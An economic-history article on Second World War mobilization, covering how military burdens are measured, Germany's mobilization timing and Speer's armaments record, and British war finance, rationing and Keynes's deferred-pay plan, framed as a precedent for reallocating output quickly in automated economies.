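# Wartime Mobilization as a Precedent for Rapid Reallocation of Output: The Second World War and Automated Economies

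## How much output went to the war, and how it is measured

Economic mobilization for war means redirecting a country's workers, factories and materials from civilian to military use. In the Second World War, the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and Germany came to spend about 42 to 70 percent of national output on the war, and most of the change took two or three years. According to VoxEU, a site where economists summarize research, the major economies spent 50 to 70 percent, compared with 30 to 60 percent in the First World War, and both wars reached the limit of what a modern economy could then sustain.

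The war record is evidence of how fast and how far an economy can change what its output is used for. Historians study this question to explain who won. Since 2023, it has also been raised by people who think about full automation, meaning an economy in which machines do all the work, including building more machines. How fast such an economy could grow depends heavily on how its output is split between new machines and consumption. Present economies consume most of what they make. If that split could change within a couple of years rather than decades, growth could speed up much sooner. The war economies are a measured example of a quick change on a large scale.

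Published figures for the same country in the same year can differ by more than twenty percentage points, usually because historians used different denominators.

### Where war spending comes from

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of the final goods and services a country produces in a year, so the steel in a tank is counted only as part of the tank. Gross national product (GNP) adds the income that residents earn abroad and subtracts what foreigners earn in the country. Of the four powers, only Britain had overseas investments large enough for the difference to matter.

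Output has a few broad uses. Households consume food, clothing and housing. Firms and governments invest, which means that they put up buildings and machines for later production. Governments also buy goods and services, for schools as well as for armies. And a country can use more than it makes if it imports more than it exports; the excess is its net imports. Write Y for output, M for net imports, C for civilian consumption (including here what the government spends on civilian services), I for investment and W for spending on the war. Everything available must go somewhere, so

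Y + M = C + I + W

and the change in war spending between two years is

ΔW = ΔY + ΔM − ΔC − ΔI.

More war spending must therefore come from economic growth, more supplies from abroad, lower civilian consumption or lower investment. The equation is an accounting identity, so it always holds and rules out any other source, but it cannot be used to identify causes. Borrowing and printing money can change who goes without, but they do not add to the goods available.

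The identity also shows that a large war effort need not mean a large sacrifice by civilians. An economy that produces 100 and spends nothing on the military leaves all 100 to civilians. If output rises to 150 and the whole increase goes to war, military spending is a third of output and civilians still have 100. If output instead falls to 70 and military spending is the same 50, civilians are left with 20.

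American planners used this arithmetic before they had spent most of the money. The Commerce Department produced its first estimate of GNP in January 1942. The College of Coastal Georgia's *How GDP Came to Be, Part Three* recounts that the estimate implied the president's proposed defense budget for 1943, $56 billion against $1.6 billion in 1940, would be feasible if production of consumer durables fell by 70 percent, business investment by 80 percent and production of basic consumer goods by 4 percent. These figures were plans, not results, but the pattern makes sense because people can't put off eating the way they can put off replacing a car for some years, or firms can put off replacing machines.

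### Levels and shifts

The military burden is military spending as a percentage of national output in a given year. The economic historian Mark Harrison compiled estimates for six powers in *The economics of World War II* (1998). Some use current prices, which are the prices of the year being measured. Others use constant prices, which are the prices of one fixed year, so that changes over time reflect only quantities.

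| Military burden, percent | 1939 | 1940 | 1941 | 1942 | 1943 | 1944 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, current prices | 1 | 2 | 11 | 31 | 42 | 42 |
| United States, constant prices | 1 | 2 | 11 | 32 | 43 | 45 |
| Britain, current prices | 15 | 44 | 53 | 52 | 55 | 53 |
| Soviet Union, constant prices | – | 17 | 28 | 61 | 61 | 53 |
| Germany, current prices | 23 | 40 | 52 | 64 | 70 | – |
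| Italy, current prices | 8 | 12 | 23 | 22 | 21 | – |
| Japan, current prices | 22 | 22 | 27 | 33 | 43 | 76 |

Italy had the lowest peak in war spending and Japan the highest. Italy never spent more than 23 percent of its output on the war, a share that Japan and Germany had roughly reached before the war became general. Japan spent a smaller share than Germany until 1944, when its share jumped to 76 percent, and its economy collapsed soon afterwards. A high share in one year therefore doesn't show that a country could have sustained it.

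These figures are levels. Ranking the countries by how fast they changed, measured by the largest rise within any two years, gives a different order.

| Country | Years | Burden at start and end, percent | Shift, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | 1940–42 | 17 to 61 | 44 |
| Japan | 1942–44 | 33 to 76 | 43 |
| Britain | 1939–41 | 15 to 53 | 38 |
| United States | 1941–43 | 11 to 42 or 43 | 31 or 32 |
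| Germany | 1939–41 | 23 to 52 | 29 |
| Italy | 1939–41 | 8 to 23 | 15 |

By 1943 Germany had the highest burden of the four main powers, but it had the smallest two-year shift. Its burden was 23 percent in 1939 and rose every year after that. Of Britain's 38-point rise, 29 points came between 1939 and 1940. Between 1941 and 1942, the Soviet burden rose by 33 points and the American burden rose by 20 or 21. These figures are calendar-year averages, so the burden must have risen faster in some months than they show.

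### Why the estimates differ

Historians long held that Britain had committed far more of its economy to the war than the United States had. The supporting figures came from B. A. Carroll's *Design for Total War* (1968), a comparative study centered on Germany, which put the share of national income committed to the war at 64 percent for Britain by 1942 and never more than 42 percent for the United States. Harrison (1988), in *Resource mobilization for World War II*, examined the calculation and found the comparison seriously misleading.

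The main difficulty in measuring the war's share of output was the choice of denominator. Gross output includes production that only replaces worn-out machines and buildings, while net output excludes it. Market prices include sales taxes and other indirect taxes, while factor cost counts only what goes to labor and to the owners of capital and land. In the wartime United States, net national product at factor cost was smaller than gross national product (GNP) at market prices by more than a fifth of GNP, so the same military spending made up a larger share of it. American military spending peaked at 42 percent of GNP at market prices, or 54 percent of net national product at factor cost.

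Carroll had used the larger total for the United States and the smaller one for Britain. Her British spending figure was also too high, because it included repayments of pre-war defense loans, and she compared fiscal-year spending with calendar-year income. Statisticians had since revised British national income, which changed the result substantially. Once Harrison measured both countries the same way, reported military spending peaked at 57 percent of net output in Britain and 54 percent in the United States, a gap of 3 points instead of 22.

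Carroll's figures for Germany had the opposite error. She divided military spending by GNP plus net imports, a total that was too large, and so concluded that Germany matched the British peak only in 1944. With the correct denominator, Germany was the most highly mobilized of the powers by 1943.

Other pairs of figures look contradictory for the same sort of reason. Broadberry and Howlett (2014), in *Lessons Learned?*, put all British government spending, civilian and military, at 49.7 percent of GDP in 1943, while the table above gives 55 percent for military spending alone. The first figure is a share of gross output at constant market prices, and the second is a share of net national expenditure at current prices.

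#### Goods that two governments counted

Under Lend-Lease, the United States supplied its allies from March 1941 without requiring ordinary payment. It recorded a tank built in Detroit and sent abroad as federal spending on national security, and the British or Soviet government recorded the same tank as part of its own war spending. Adding up the Allied burdens, or comparing them country by country, therefore counts the tank twice.

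Harrison therefore calculated two measures. Measure I covers all the resources a country used for its own war effort, wherever they came from, as a share of its output. For the United States, this means subtracting what it sent to allies. Measure II covers the war resources a country financed from its own production, whoever used them. It includes the American exports and subtracts net imports from the British, Soviet and German figures.

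| | Measure I: used by the country | Measure II: financed at home | Share of |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 1944 | 47 | 54 | net output |
| Britain, 1943 | 57 | 47 | net output |
| Germany, 1943 | 76 | 60 | net output |
| Soviet Union, 1942 | 61 | 56 | GNP |
| Soviet Union, 1943 | 61 | 51 | GNP |

The Soviet rows come from Harrison (1998), in *The Soviet Union*, which replaced the higher percentages in the 1988 article. The earlier figures were based on crudely adjusted official data and some guesswork.

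Britain is ten percentage points ahead of the United States on measure I but seven points behind on measure II. Measure I fits a study of what a country gave priority to, and measure II is the one to use for how much of its own production an economy can redirect. The speed of mobilization also differs between the measures. On measure II, the American share rose 39 points between 1941 and 1943, from 14 to 53 percent. The British share rose 33 points between 1939 and 1941, from 8 to 41 percent, and the German share rose 20 points over the same period. Measure II assumes that net imports relieved the military budget by their full value, so it is a lower bound for the countries that received supplies and an upper bound for the United States.

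The British and American figures in the familiar 1998 table are also measured differently. Britain's 55 percent is a share of a net total and includes supplies from abroad, while the United States' 42 percent is a share of gross output. Concluding from these figures that Britain turned over more of its own production would repeat Carroll's mistake on a smaller scale.

Britain again ranks above the United States when mobilization is measured by people instead of output. By 1943, 45 percent of the British working population was in uniform or in munitions and related industries, against 35 percent of the American. Harrison attributes part of the difference to the high productivity of American war plants, which needed fewer workers for a given output. A country can therefore devote a larger share of its production to war with a smaller share of its workers, so the two measures can rank countries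 differently when productivity varies this much.

#### Current and constant prices

Valuing output at current rather than constant prices makes an enormous difference for the Soviet Union but almost none for the United States and Germany. It seems to make almost none for Britain either, since the British general price index and retail index moved nearly together through the war.

The share of output that goes to war can depend heavily on which prices are used to measure it. Suppose a country produces 20 units of weapons and 80 units of food, all at a price of 1, so weapons are 20 percent of output. When war comes, it produces 40 units of each. At the old prices, weapons are now half of output. But if mass production has cut the price of weapons to 0.6 and scarcity has doubled the price of food, weapons are worth 24 and food 80 at the new prices. Weapons are then only 23 percent of output,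 even though the country produces twice as many weapons and half as much food as before.

Something close to this happened in the Soviet Union. By 1943 weapon prices had fallen by about 40 percent, while food on the markets where collective farmers sold their surplus cost ten times its pre-war price, so the price of food relative to weapons had risen about seventeenfold. Soviet officials calculated the effect during the war. Defense took 38 percent of net material product (the Soviet version of national income, which left out most services) in 1942 at current prices and 57 percent at pre-war prices.

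Harrison takes the lower figure seriously because it reflects how costly it had become to keep civilians alive, which limited how much the government could divert to the army. The higher figure is the better guide to how far the composition of production had changed, but even 57 percent was probably too low. Official indexes missed part of the collapse in civilian goods, because factories passed off price increases as growth, and much of the rise in weapons output, because new models came in at lower prices. Harrison therefore rebuilt Soviet output from more than 250 series of physical products and put the war's share at 61 percent of GNP.

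### What was left for everything else

We cannot tell from a burden alone how much people went without, because total output was changing too. In Britain, by Broadberry and Howlett's figures, consumption fell from 78.8 percent of GDP in 1938 to 51.9 percent in 1943, a drop of a third in its share. But output grew by 27 percent in those years, so the quantity consumed fell by about a sixth.

Non-war output is everything an economy produces for purposes other than the war, including civilian consumption, investment and civilian government. It equals GDP multiplied by one minus the military burden. Harrison's overview has both series, with GDP in billions of dollars at 1990 prices. The table below uses the constant-price burden for the United States and the Soviet Union.

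| | GDP | Burden, percent | Non-war output | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 1940–44 | 943 to 1,499 | 2 to 45 | 924 to 824 | −11% |
| Britain, 1939–43 | 287 to 361 | 15 to 55 | 244 to 162 | −33% |
| Germany, 1939–43 | 384 to 426 | 23 to 70 | 296 to 128 | −57% |
| Soviet Union, 1940–42 | 417 to 274 | 17 to 61 | 346 to 107 | −69% |

The burdens at the end of each period range from 45 to 70 percent, but the losses range much more widely, from 11 to 69 percent. Differences in growth account for most of the spread in losses. American output rose by well over half in four years, so the United States could build an enormous war sector largely from additional output. Soviet output fell by a third in two years, so everything the army gained had to come out of what remained.

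The American result is the least certain of the four, because it is a small difference between two large numbers. Using the current-price burden of 42 percent for 1944 makes the fall 6 percent instead of 11. The fall from 1941 to 1943 is 18 percent, but in 1941 civilian production was booming and the war burden was still only 11 percent.

Harrison estimated in 1988 that output growth covered about two-thirds of the increase in American war outlays, just over half of the increase in domestically financed British outlays, and up to a third of the German increase. The American share depends on the output series used. American output rose 52 percent from 1939 to 1944 in the 1988 article's series, and 72 percent in the 1998 overview's. With the later series, growth would cover more than nine-tenths of the increase in American war outlays.

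Falling output also inflates the Soviet lead in speed. Real defense outlays rose from 44 to 101 billion rubles between 1940 and 1942, at 1937 prices. If GNP had stayed at its 1940 level, that increase would have raised defense's share of GNP from 17 to 40 percent. The other 21 points of the 44-point rise came from the fall in GNP. The increase in war spending over each country's fastest two years, as a share of its output at the start, was smallest in the Soviet Union at about 23 percent, compared with 33 percent in Germany, 44 in the United States and 49 in Britain. The British figure includes a good deal that came from overseas. This ranking may be a better guide than the usual one to how quickly an economy can build up a new line of production, though it does not adjust for the invasion of the Soviet Union during those years.

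The non-war figures are rough in other ways. The burdens are shares of different totals: GNP for the United States and Germany, GNP at factor cost for the Soviet Union, and net national expenditure for Britain. The calculation applies them all to GDP for simplicity, which probably overstates the British fall because a net total is smaller than a gross one. It also assumes that all war spending was met from domestic production, although net imports at their peak equaled about a sixth of national income in both Britain and Germany. Excluding net imports from Soviet defense outlays reduces the Soviet fall from 69 to 65 percent.

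Non-war output also differs from what people had to live on. The military budget paid for soldiers' food, clothing and housing, so when a country called up millions of men, their upkeep moved from non-war to war output. Harrison makes this point about Germany, where a large military burden did not necessarily mean an equal loss of consumption. In the Soviet case, the population had also changed. The territory under German occupation in 1942 had held some 62 million of the 167 million people who lived within the Soviet borders of 1938, and part of the missing output was what the farms, mines and factories there had produced.

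## Germany, 1933 to 1944: when was the economy mobilized?

Germany began mobilizing before the other three powers, so its record is the first place to look for how soon a government can hold down consumption to make arms. Historians disagree about when Germany did this. In one account, Hitler's government fought its first campaigns with limited resources and spared civilians until 1942. In the account most historians now prefer, it restricted civilian consumption from the start of the war or earlier. Both accounts have to explain why Germany spent about half its output on the war in 1941 but made no more munitions than in 1940.

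### Rearmament out of a slump

Hitler took office in January 1933, when the Depression had left much of German industry idle. Military spending rose from 1 percent of output in 1933 to 10 percent in 1935, according to the historian Adam Tooze's *The Wages of Destruction*. Tooze considers this a larger reallocation than any capitalist state had made in peacetime, according to *Hitler's American dream*, a review of the book in Times Higher Education. The share rose faster in wartime, by 29 percentage points between 1939 and 1941, compared with 9 points between 1933 and 1935. For 1938, the review gives 20 percent and Harrison gives about one-sixth of national income, probably because the two count military spending or output differently. Germany's weapons production between 1935 and 1939 equaled that of the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union combined.

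Germany's rearmament between 1932 and 1938 did not require a cut in civilian consumption. The increase in GNP was almost three times the increase in military spending, so growth could pay for the whole arms program and leave nearly two-thirds of the extra output for other uses. Rearmament did hold back the recovery of consumption, since households might otherwise have had more of that growth. The slack ran out in 1938, when unemployment fell below 4 percent. After that, producing more arms required producing less of something else or getting more goods from abroad.

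### The "Blitzkrieg economy"

The first view goes back to Nicholas Kaldor's *The German War Economy* (1946), Burton Klein's *Germany's Economic Preparations for War* (1959) and Alan Milward's *The German Economy at War* (1965). It holds that Germany meant to win by Blitzkrieg ("lightning war"), a series of short campaigns that needed relatively few soldiers and weapons, so Germany did not need to turn its whole economy over to war. The plan failed in December 1941, when the Red Army stopped the German advance near Moscow and the United States entered the war. On this view, Germany mobilized in earnest only after Albert Speer became armaments minister in February 1942. Kaldor considered Speer's administration the one great success of the German war economy.

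The regime had a political reason to limit hardship for civilians. German leaders remembered 1918, when malnutrition and a wave of strikes spread through the country under the Allied blockade. *Britain and Germany in WW2*, an account of the economic warfare between the two countries, describes how strongly this memory influenced their planning.

The statistical evidence for the thesis looks strong at first. Raymond Goldsmith, who had headed economic planning at the American War Production Board, valued every country's munitions at 1944 American prices. His total for Germany did not change between 1940 and 1941, while his total for Britain nearly doubled.

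| | 1940 | 1941 | 1942 | 1943 | 1944 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German munitions, $ billion | 6 | 6 | 8.5 | 13.5 | 17 |
| British munitions, $ billion | 3.5 | 6.5 | 9 | 11 | 11 |
| German military burden, percent | 40 | 52 | 64 | 70 | – |
| German combat aircraft, thousands | 6.6 | 8.4 | 11.6 | 19.3 | 34.1 |
| German tanks and self-propelled guns, thousands | 2.2 | 3.8 | 6.2 | 10.7 | 18.3 |
| German submarines | 40 | 196 | 244 | 270 | 189 |

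Employment figures seem to support the same conclusion. The industries that supply a war (armaments, shipbuilding, engineering, metalworking and chemicals) employed 14.1 percent of the German working population in 1939 and 14.2 percent in 1943. In Britain, their share rose from 15.8 to 23 percent.

But the third row of the table shows that the military burden reached 52 percent in 1941, before Speer took office, which is hard to reconcile with a lightly mobilized economy.

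### How early civilians lost out

Richard Overy argued against the thesis for years, notably in *War and Economy in the Third Reich* (1994). He held that Germany had mobilized steadily and that its people had lost more consumption than the older histories allowed. Harrison came to accept much of this. In his 1998 overview, he drew on Overy to argue that the civilian economy was already highly mobilized early in the war, and that any slack lay in military industry's wasteful use of materials and parts. He listed his own 1988 article among the works that had got this wrong. By 2012, when Scherner published *'Armament in depth' or 'armament in breadth'?*, most scholars no longer believed that Germany had followed a premeditated Blitzkrieg strategy, although they still disputed how far it had prepared its economy for a long war.

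Harrison's 1988 article gives figures for real output and for war spending financed at home (his measure II), which allow a year-by-year check. By the accounting identity, the output left after that spending equals consumption plus investment, including goods from abroad. The last row below is the remaining share multiplied by real output.

| | 1939 | 1940 | 1941 | 1942 | 1943 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
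| Real GNP, 1939 = 100 | 100 | 100 | 102 | 105 | 116 |
| War spending financed at home, percent of national income | 24 | 36 | 44 | 52 | 60 |
| Left for consumption and investment, 1939 = 100 | 100 | 84 | 75 | 66 | 61 |

Nearly two-thirds of the fall had happened by 1941. The largest drop, 16 percent, came in 1940, when output did not grow. The total fall of 39 percent is smaller than the 57 percent given earlier for German non-war output, mainly because the 39 percent figure includes supplies from abroad, which Germany took largely from the countries it occupied.

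These figures include investment and civilian government spending and are not adjusted for population, so they do not measure consumption per head. They also apply shares at current prices to real output, which makes little difference for Germany.

Harrison makes the best objection to reading the household consumption figures as a measure of hardship. Soldiers' upkeep moved into the military budget, which lowered household consumption even if everyone still at home ate as well as before.

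By a rough calculation, soldiers' upkeep might account for a third or two-fifths of the apparent fall in civilian consumption. Germany and Austria together had about 75 million people in 1938, and 7.3 million men were in uniform by 1941. If all of these men had been civilians in 1939, each consuming as much as the average person, their move into the military would have cut civilian consumption by about 10 percent with no one at home worse off. It actually fell by 25 percent. By 1943, with 9.5 million in uniform, the same calculation explains about 13 points of a 39-point fall. Including the 4.5 million men who were already serving in 1939 inflates these estimates, while assuming average consumption lowers them, since grown men eat more than the average person.

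The remaining cut before 1942 is still substantial, so the claim that Germany left its civilian economy alone until Speer looks wrong. It is less certain how much of the cut fell on food and clothing, because part of it could have come from housing and other civilian building. However, Harrison notes that German makers of capital goods had enough influence to keep investment relatively high during the war. If investment fell proportionally less than the civilian total, consumption must have fallen proportionally more.

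### Soldiers, plants and machines

If Germany mobilized its economy early, there must be another reason why munitions output was flat in 1941. On Harrison's 1998 figures, real military spending rose by more than a third between 1940 and 1941, but much of the increase went to personnel. In 1939 Germany spent 1.9 times as much on munitions as on military pay, and by 1941 only 0.8 times as much, compared with 3.4 times in Britain. The armed forces grew faster than their supply of weapons, so annual munitions output per soldier fell from about $1,100 to $800.

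The flat total may also make the factories' performance look worse than it was. As the table shows, output of tanks, aircraft and submarines all rose in 1941. These counts leave out ammunition, which made up a large share of all armaments, according to *Machine tools and mass production in the armaments boom* (Ristuccia and Tooze, 2013). A fall in ammunition output would explain how the total stayed flat while these counts rose, and would mean that the factories partly changed what they made in 1941.

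The employment figures have similar problems. Harrison points out that a firm could switch from civilian to war work without leaving its industrial category. An engineering works that stopped making printing presses and started making gun barrels still counted as engineering. Many workers had also moved before the comparison starts. By Ristuccia and Tooze's figures, employment in German metalworking rose by 45 percent between 1936 and 1939, and by another 35 percent by 1944. The second rise is hard to reconcile with a flat share for war-related industry, which suggests that the two series cover different workers.

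Germany was also building factories. Scherner (2010), in *Nazi Germany's preparation for war*, re-estimated industrial investment from previously neglected sources and found a boom from 1936 or 1937 that was aimed mainly at widening the industrial base for war. Budraß, Scherner and Streb (2005), in *Demystifying the German “armament miracle” during World War II*, studied the annual audits of seven firms that made up about half the aircraft industry. The firms' published accounts understated their plant, because tax rules let them write off new buildings and machines much faster than these wore out, and because leased factories did not appear on their balance sheets. Budraß, Scherner and Streb corrected for both and found that plant and equipment had grown by an average of 18.3 percent a year before 1941, and the number of manual workers by 24.5 percent.

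American investigators who surveyed German industry at the end of the war estimated that it had more machine tools per worker than American industry. They concluded that German firms had hoarded tools as a hedge against inflation. Ristuccia and Tooze tested this by matching German censuses of machine tools from 1935 and 1938 with surveys by the trade magazine *American Machinist*. They found that the two countries used much the same kinds of machine in different proportions, and that by 1945 Germany had converged on the American mix. Investment also contributed more to the growth of output in Germany than in the United States. This is difficult to explain if the machines were mostly a store of value, and it supports the view that some of the resources Germany diverted early in the war later added to its productive capacity.

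### Speer's "armaments miracle"

According to the index that Speer's ministry compiled, German arms production more than tripled between early 1942 and July 1944, despite ever heavier bombing. The number of arms workers inside Germany grew by only about 30 percent. Output per worker would therefore have more than doubled.

Historians usually credit Speer's reforms. The ministry cut the number of weapon types, made small design changes less often, dropped polishing and lacquering that didn't make weapons more effective, and made firms share their methods. In May 1942 the government also replaced cost-plus contracts with fixed prices. Cost-plus contracts had paid a firm its costs plus a percentage of those costs as profit, so a firm that saved money earned less.

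Budraß and colleagues object first to the armaments index. Speer's officials chose January and February 1942 as its base because output was low in those months, and this starting point also hid the growth between 1938 and 1940. The index included weapons made in occupied countries, but the worker count left out the people who made them. The index also counted repaired aircraft along with new ones.

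Their second objection comes from the audits. In the seven aircraft firms, productivity grew fastest before Speer arrived.

| | 1938 | 1939 | 1940 | 1941 | 1942 | 1943 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in value added per manual worker, percent | 17.3 | 17.3 | 9.2 | 6.0 | 3.5 | 3.7 |

The aviation ministry adopted fixed prices for series production in 1937, five years before the general order. In 1938 it concentrated much of the industry on one bomber, the Junkers Ju 88, and the firms involved were already exchanging technical knowledge. Speer did not have direct control of aircraft production until March 1944. Aircraft made up about 40 percent of German armaments, so for a large part of the supposed miracle, the standard explanation dates the changes too late and credits the wrong ministry.

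The paper attributes most of the early gains to learning. The three firms for which it has figures needed on average 100,000 working hours to build a Ju 88 in October 1939 and 15,317 in August 1941. Managers probably did the learning, since few workers stayed long enough to master a job. Junkers lost between a fifth and a third of its employees every year, and newcomers made up about 40 percent of the workforce. The firms improved how they organized production. At Siebel, a smaller producer, assembly lines and more interchangeable parts helped cut the number of workers needed for the final assembly of one bomber from 9 to 2.2 between 1941 and 1943.

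The yearly growth rates probably make the Speer period look worse than it was. They measure output by value, and the state kept cutting the price it paid for aircraft, so the same bomber counted for less each year. By the end of the 1942/43 accounting year, Junkers needed about 7,000 hours of labor to build a Ju 88, less than half the three-firm average of August 1941. Progress under Speer was therefore considerable, but it continued a decline in hours that had begun in 1939. After 1941 the firms raised output mainly by adding plant and workers, increasingly foreign forced laborers, and by using their capacity more fully.

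Aircraft may also be a special case. Budrass, Scherner and Streb (2010) acknowledge this in *Fixed‐price contracts, learning, and outsourcing*, claiming only that output and productivity grew continuously "at least in the aircraft industry". Tank output tripled between 1942 and 1944, and we cannot judge from audits of aircraft firms whether Speer deserves the credit for that. Ristuccia and Tooze's figures cover metalworking as a whole, where output doubled between 1939 and 1944 and output per worker rose by about half. They regard this productivity increase as a lower bound, because so many of the workers were half-starved forced laborers. Even so, a rise of a half in five years is much slower than a doubling in two and a half.

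### The delay between spending and weapons

This continuous growth meant that the military burden ran well ahead of production. In 1941 the burden was about three-quarters of its 1943 level, but munitions output was 44 percent of its 1943 level and 35 percent of its 1944 level. Germany had also chosen to spend heavily on soldiers, so only part of the gap reflects the time factories need to get going. The Ju 88 gives a cleaner measure of that time. The aviation ministry chose it as a main weapon in May 1938, and firms began production in 1939 and 1940. By one estimate, the production lines were fully broken in only around the end of 1941, three and a half years after the decision, even though the industry already made bombers.

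When a plant changed products, it lost some of the efficiency it had gained from experience. A new version of the Ju 88 raised the hours of work needed per aircraft for a few months in spring 1941. The Heinkel works at Oranienburg had the highest productivity of the seven firms in 1940, when the ministry moved it from building complete bombers to making Ju 88 wings. Its productivity then fell, and it fell again after 1942, when the plant switched to another bomber and had to train large numbers of concentration camp prisoners at the same time. In mid-1943 the ministry told Henschel, one of the most efficient producers, to prepare for a new heavy fighter. It withdrew the order when the changeover was almost complete, so Henschel went back to the Ju 88, which the ministry canceled in 1944.

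## Britain, 1939 to 1945: rationing and deferred pay

Britain began rearming in 1935, two years after Germany, and spent far less. Defense took only 7 percent of its national income in 1938. The government dropped its "ten-year rule", a planning assumption that no major war would come within a decade, but put most of the new money into ships and aircraft. According to Harrison, officials feared financial instability more than attack, even though unemployment was widespread. Until March 1938 they held that rearmament must not interfere with normal trade. They then planned for a war of "limited liability", which spared them the cost of re-equipping the army, until Germany occupied Prague in March 1939.

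Mobilization did not speed up much at first after the declaration of war in September 1939. Two statistical chapters of the official war history, *Part II. Period of the Anglo-French Alliance* and *Part IV. From Pearl Harbor to Normandy*, put war spending at £20 million a week in September 1939 and £34 million in May 1940. It jumped to £52 million in June 1940, when France surrendered, and reached £88 million by December 1941. The chapters also show which other uses of national income fell to allow for this spending.

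| Percent of national income | 1939 | 1941 | Change, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| War | 15 | 52 | +37 |
| Civilian consumption | 75 | 58 | −17 |
| Civilian government | 9 | 7 | −2 |
| Net investment at home | 6 | −5 | −11 |
| Net lending abroad | −5 | −12 | −7 |

Less than half of the shift came from lower consumption. Another 11 points came from cutting investment, which by 1941 was too low to make up for wear on buildings and machines. A further 7 points came from abroad, as Britain sold foreign assets and ran up debts to pay for imports. Neither source could last indefinitely, so the longer the war went on, the more Britain had to rely on holding consumption down.

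### Keynes's plan

The economist John Maynard Keynes worked out how to do this in *How to Pay for the War* (1940), before most of the spending had begun. He argued that in peacetime, output can rise when people spend more because there are idle workers and plants. In a war, the government uses everything the economy can produce beyond a set amount for civilians, so extra work earns people more money without giving them more to buy. Any one person can still get more by spending more, but only if someone else gets less.

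He estimated the amounts for one year at pre-war prices. Output was about £4,800 million, and better organization might add £825 million. Cutting investment and postponing repairs could free £450 million, and the country could safely draw £350 million from abroad. These three sources came to £1,625 million. He expected government spending to rise by £1,850 million, so consumption would have to fall by £225 million, while the people producing the extra output earned £825 million more than before.

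The rest of the problem was to find the money without letting prices rise.

| £ million a year | |
|---|---|
| Extra government spending | 1,850 |
| Covered by postponed repairs | −150 |
| Covered from abroad | −350 |
| Covered by voluntary saving | −400 |
| **Still to come out of private incomes** | **950** |
| New taxes | −500 |
| **Remaining gap** | **450** |

The rich could not fill this gap by themselves. If the government had taken every pound of income above £500 a year, it would have raised £625 million, two-thirds of the £950 million. People earning £5 a week or less made up 88 percent of the population and accounted for about two-thirds of consumption, so some of the money had to come from them.

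In Keynes's example, people have £3,900 million to spend on goods worth £3,250 million at pre-war prices. If the government does nothing to curb this spending, prices rise by 20 percent, and the extra £650 million goes to the sellers as profit. The government then taxes most of that profit and borrows much of the rest. Workers demand higher wages to catch up, but spending those wages pushes prices up again. If wages have risen 40 percent after two years, prices have risen 68 percent. Inflation pays for a war, as it did in 1914–18, but only because wages lag behind prices. Workers never get back the consumption they gave up, and business owners end up holding the government's debt.

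Keynes proposed that the government openly withhold a share of every income above a basic minimum. The share would rise steeply with income. Part of it would be tax, and the rest would be deferred pay, held in a blocked savings account that earned interest. The government would release these savings in the slump Keynes expected after the war, when extra spending would put unemployed people back to work. A capital levy, a one-time tax on wealth, would fund the repayments.

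The plan also included an allowance of 5 shillings a week for each child and a cheap ration of necessities. It would have withheld 10 shillings and sixpence from a married man earning 75 shillings, but if he had two children he would have received 10 shillings in allowances. Keynes estimated that people on £5 a week or less would consume as much in total as before the war, and that everyone above that would consume about a third less. Toye (1999), in *Keynes, the Labour Movement, and "How to Pay for the War"*, argues that Keynes thought the plan could not succeed without Labour's support and reshaped it with that in mind.

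In *How to Pay for the War*, Keynes accepted rationing for particular necessities in short supply, such as bacon or sugar, but not as a way to reduce total spending. He argued that because people's tastes differ, identical rations of everything would waste goods on people who did not want them. No government could issue coupons for every article, and people would spend their money on whatever was left unrationed. If rationing did cover everything, people would be left with income they could not spend, a result that deferred pay could achieve with far less trouble.

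### What the 1941 budget adopted

In April 1941 the chancellor of the exchequer, Sir Kingsley Wood, built his budget around the same calculation. He told Parliament that planned spending exceeded the money in sight by about £500 million, according to the official record (Hansard, 1941). He expected additional private saving to cover roughly half the gap and proposed £250 million of new taxes for the rest.

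The standard rate of income tax rose to 50 percent, and the top rate to 97.5 percent. As Hansard records, Wood also cut the tax-free allowances, which made more than two million additional people liable for income tax. The extra tax that a person paid because of the smaller allowances became a post-war credit, which the government promised to repay after the war. A single man on 45 shillings a week, who had paid no income tax the year before, now paid 2 shillings a week and would get all of it back. A married man with two children and £2,000 a year paid £176 more and would get back £65, the maximum.

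*Financial Policy 1939-45*, an official history (Sayers 1956), explains why the credits took this form. The tax authorities did not know most taxpayers' total income, so they could not run the sliding scale Keynes had designed, but they could work out what a change in allowances had cost each person. This restriction also limited how much the credits raised. They brought in an average of £121 million a year during the war, about 3 percent of war spending, while Keynes had wanted £550 million for a smaller war than the one Britain fought. The slump in which Keynes meant to release the credits never arrived, and inflation reduced their value.

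Ordinary taxes raised much more. Keynes had hoped for £500 million of extra tax revenue, but according to Hansard, Wood expected to collect nearly £1,000 million more than in the last pre-war year. Higher prices explain some of the difference, but at pre-war prices the increase was still around £750 million.

Saving, including money set aside for future tax bills, also rose from 3 percent of personal income in 1938 to 15 percent, or nearly £1 billion, in 1941. Not all of this saving was fully voluntary. *Household behaviour under rationing*, which compares Britain, the United States, Ireland and Sweden, describes households that were severely restricted in what they could buy and saved much more. Some may have saved out of caution, and others to buy goods once they were available again. Britain in effect deferred a great deal of pay, but mostly by leaving people with little to spend it on,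 the roundabout method Keynes had warned against.

### How rationing worked

Food rationing began in January 1940 with bacon, butter and sugar, and later extended to meat, tea, cooking fats, jam and cheese. Each person registered with a shop and could buy a fixed amount every week at a controlled price. The ration was the same for rich and poor, with some exceptions such as extra cheese for miners and farm workers. The government rationed meat by price instead of weight, so a family could choose a small piece of an expensive cut or a larger piece of a cheap one.

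A flat ration works only if there is enough of a food for everyone to have some each week. Supplies of canned fish and dried fruit were too small and irregular for that, so in December 1941 the Ministry of Food introduced points. Everyone received the same number every four weeks and could spend them on any listed food in any shop. When a food ran short, the ministry raised the number of points needed to buy it. Shoppers still needed money, but the points worked like a second currency. Letting people choose among the listed foods partly answered Keynes's objection about differing tastes.

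Clothes rationing began in June 1941 on the same principle. Each person had 66 coupons for the first year and fewer later, and a man's suit took 26. A garment required the same number of coupons whatever its price, so richer people could get more wear out of each coupon by buying better clothes. The government introduced the Utility scheme partly to address this. It set specifications for clothes, and later furniture, that saved labor and material, and it controlled their prices. It reserved most new furniture for newly married couples and people whose homes had been bombed.

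The government also reorganized the factories that still made civilian goods. Under its "concentration" policy, announced in March 1941, firms in an industry combined their production in a few plants running at full capacity and closed the others, which released workers and floor space for the war. The number of people manufacturing goods for the home market fell from 5.6 million in mid-1939 to 2.4 million in mid-1943, though most of those who left were probably conscripted or drawn to war work rather than released by concentration.

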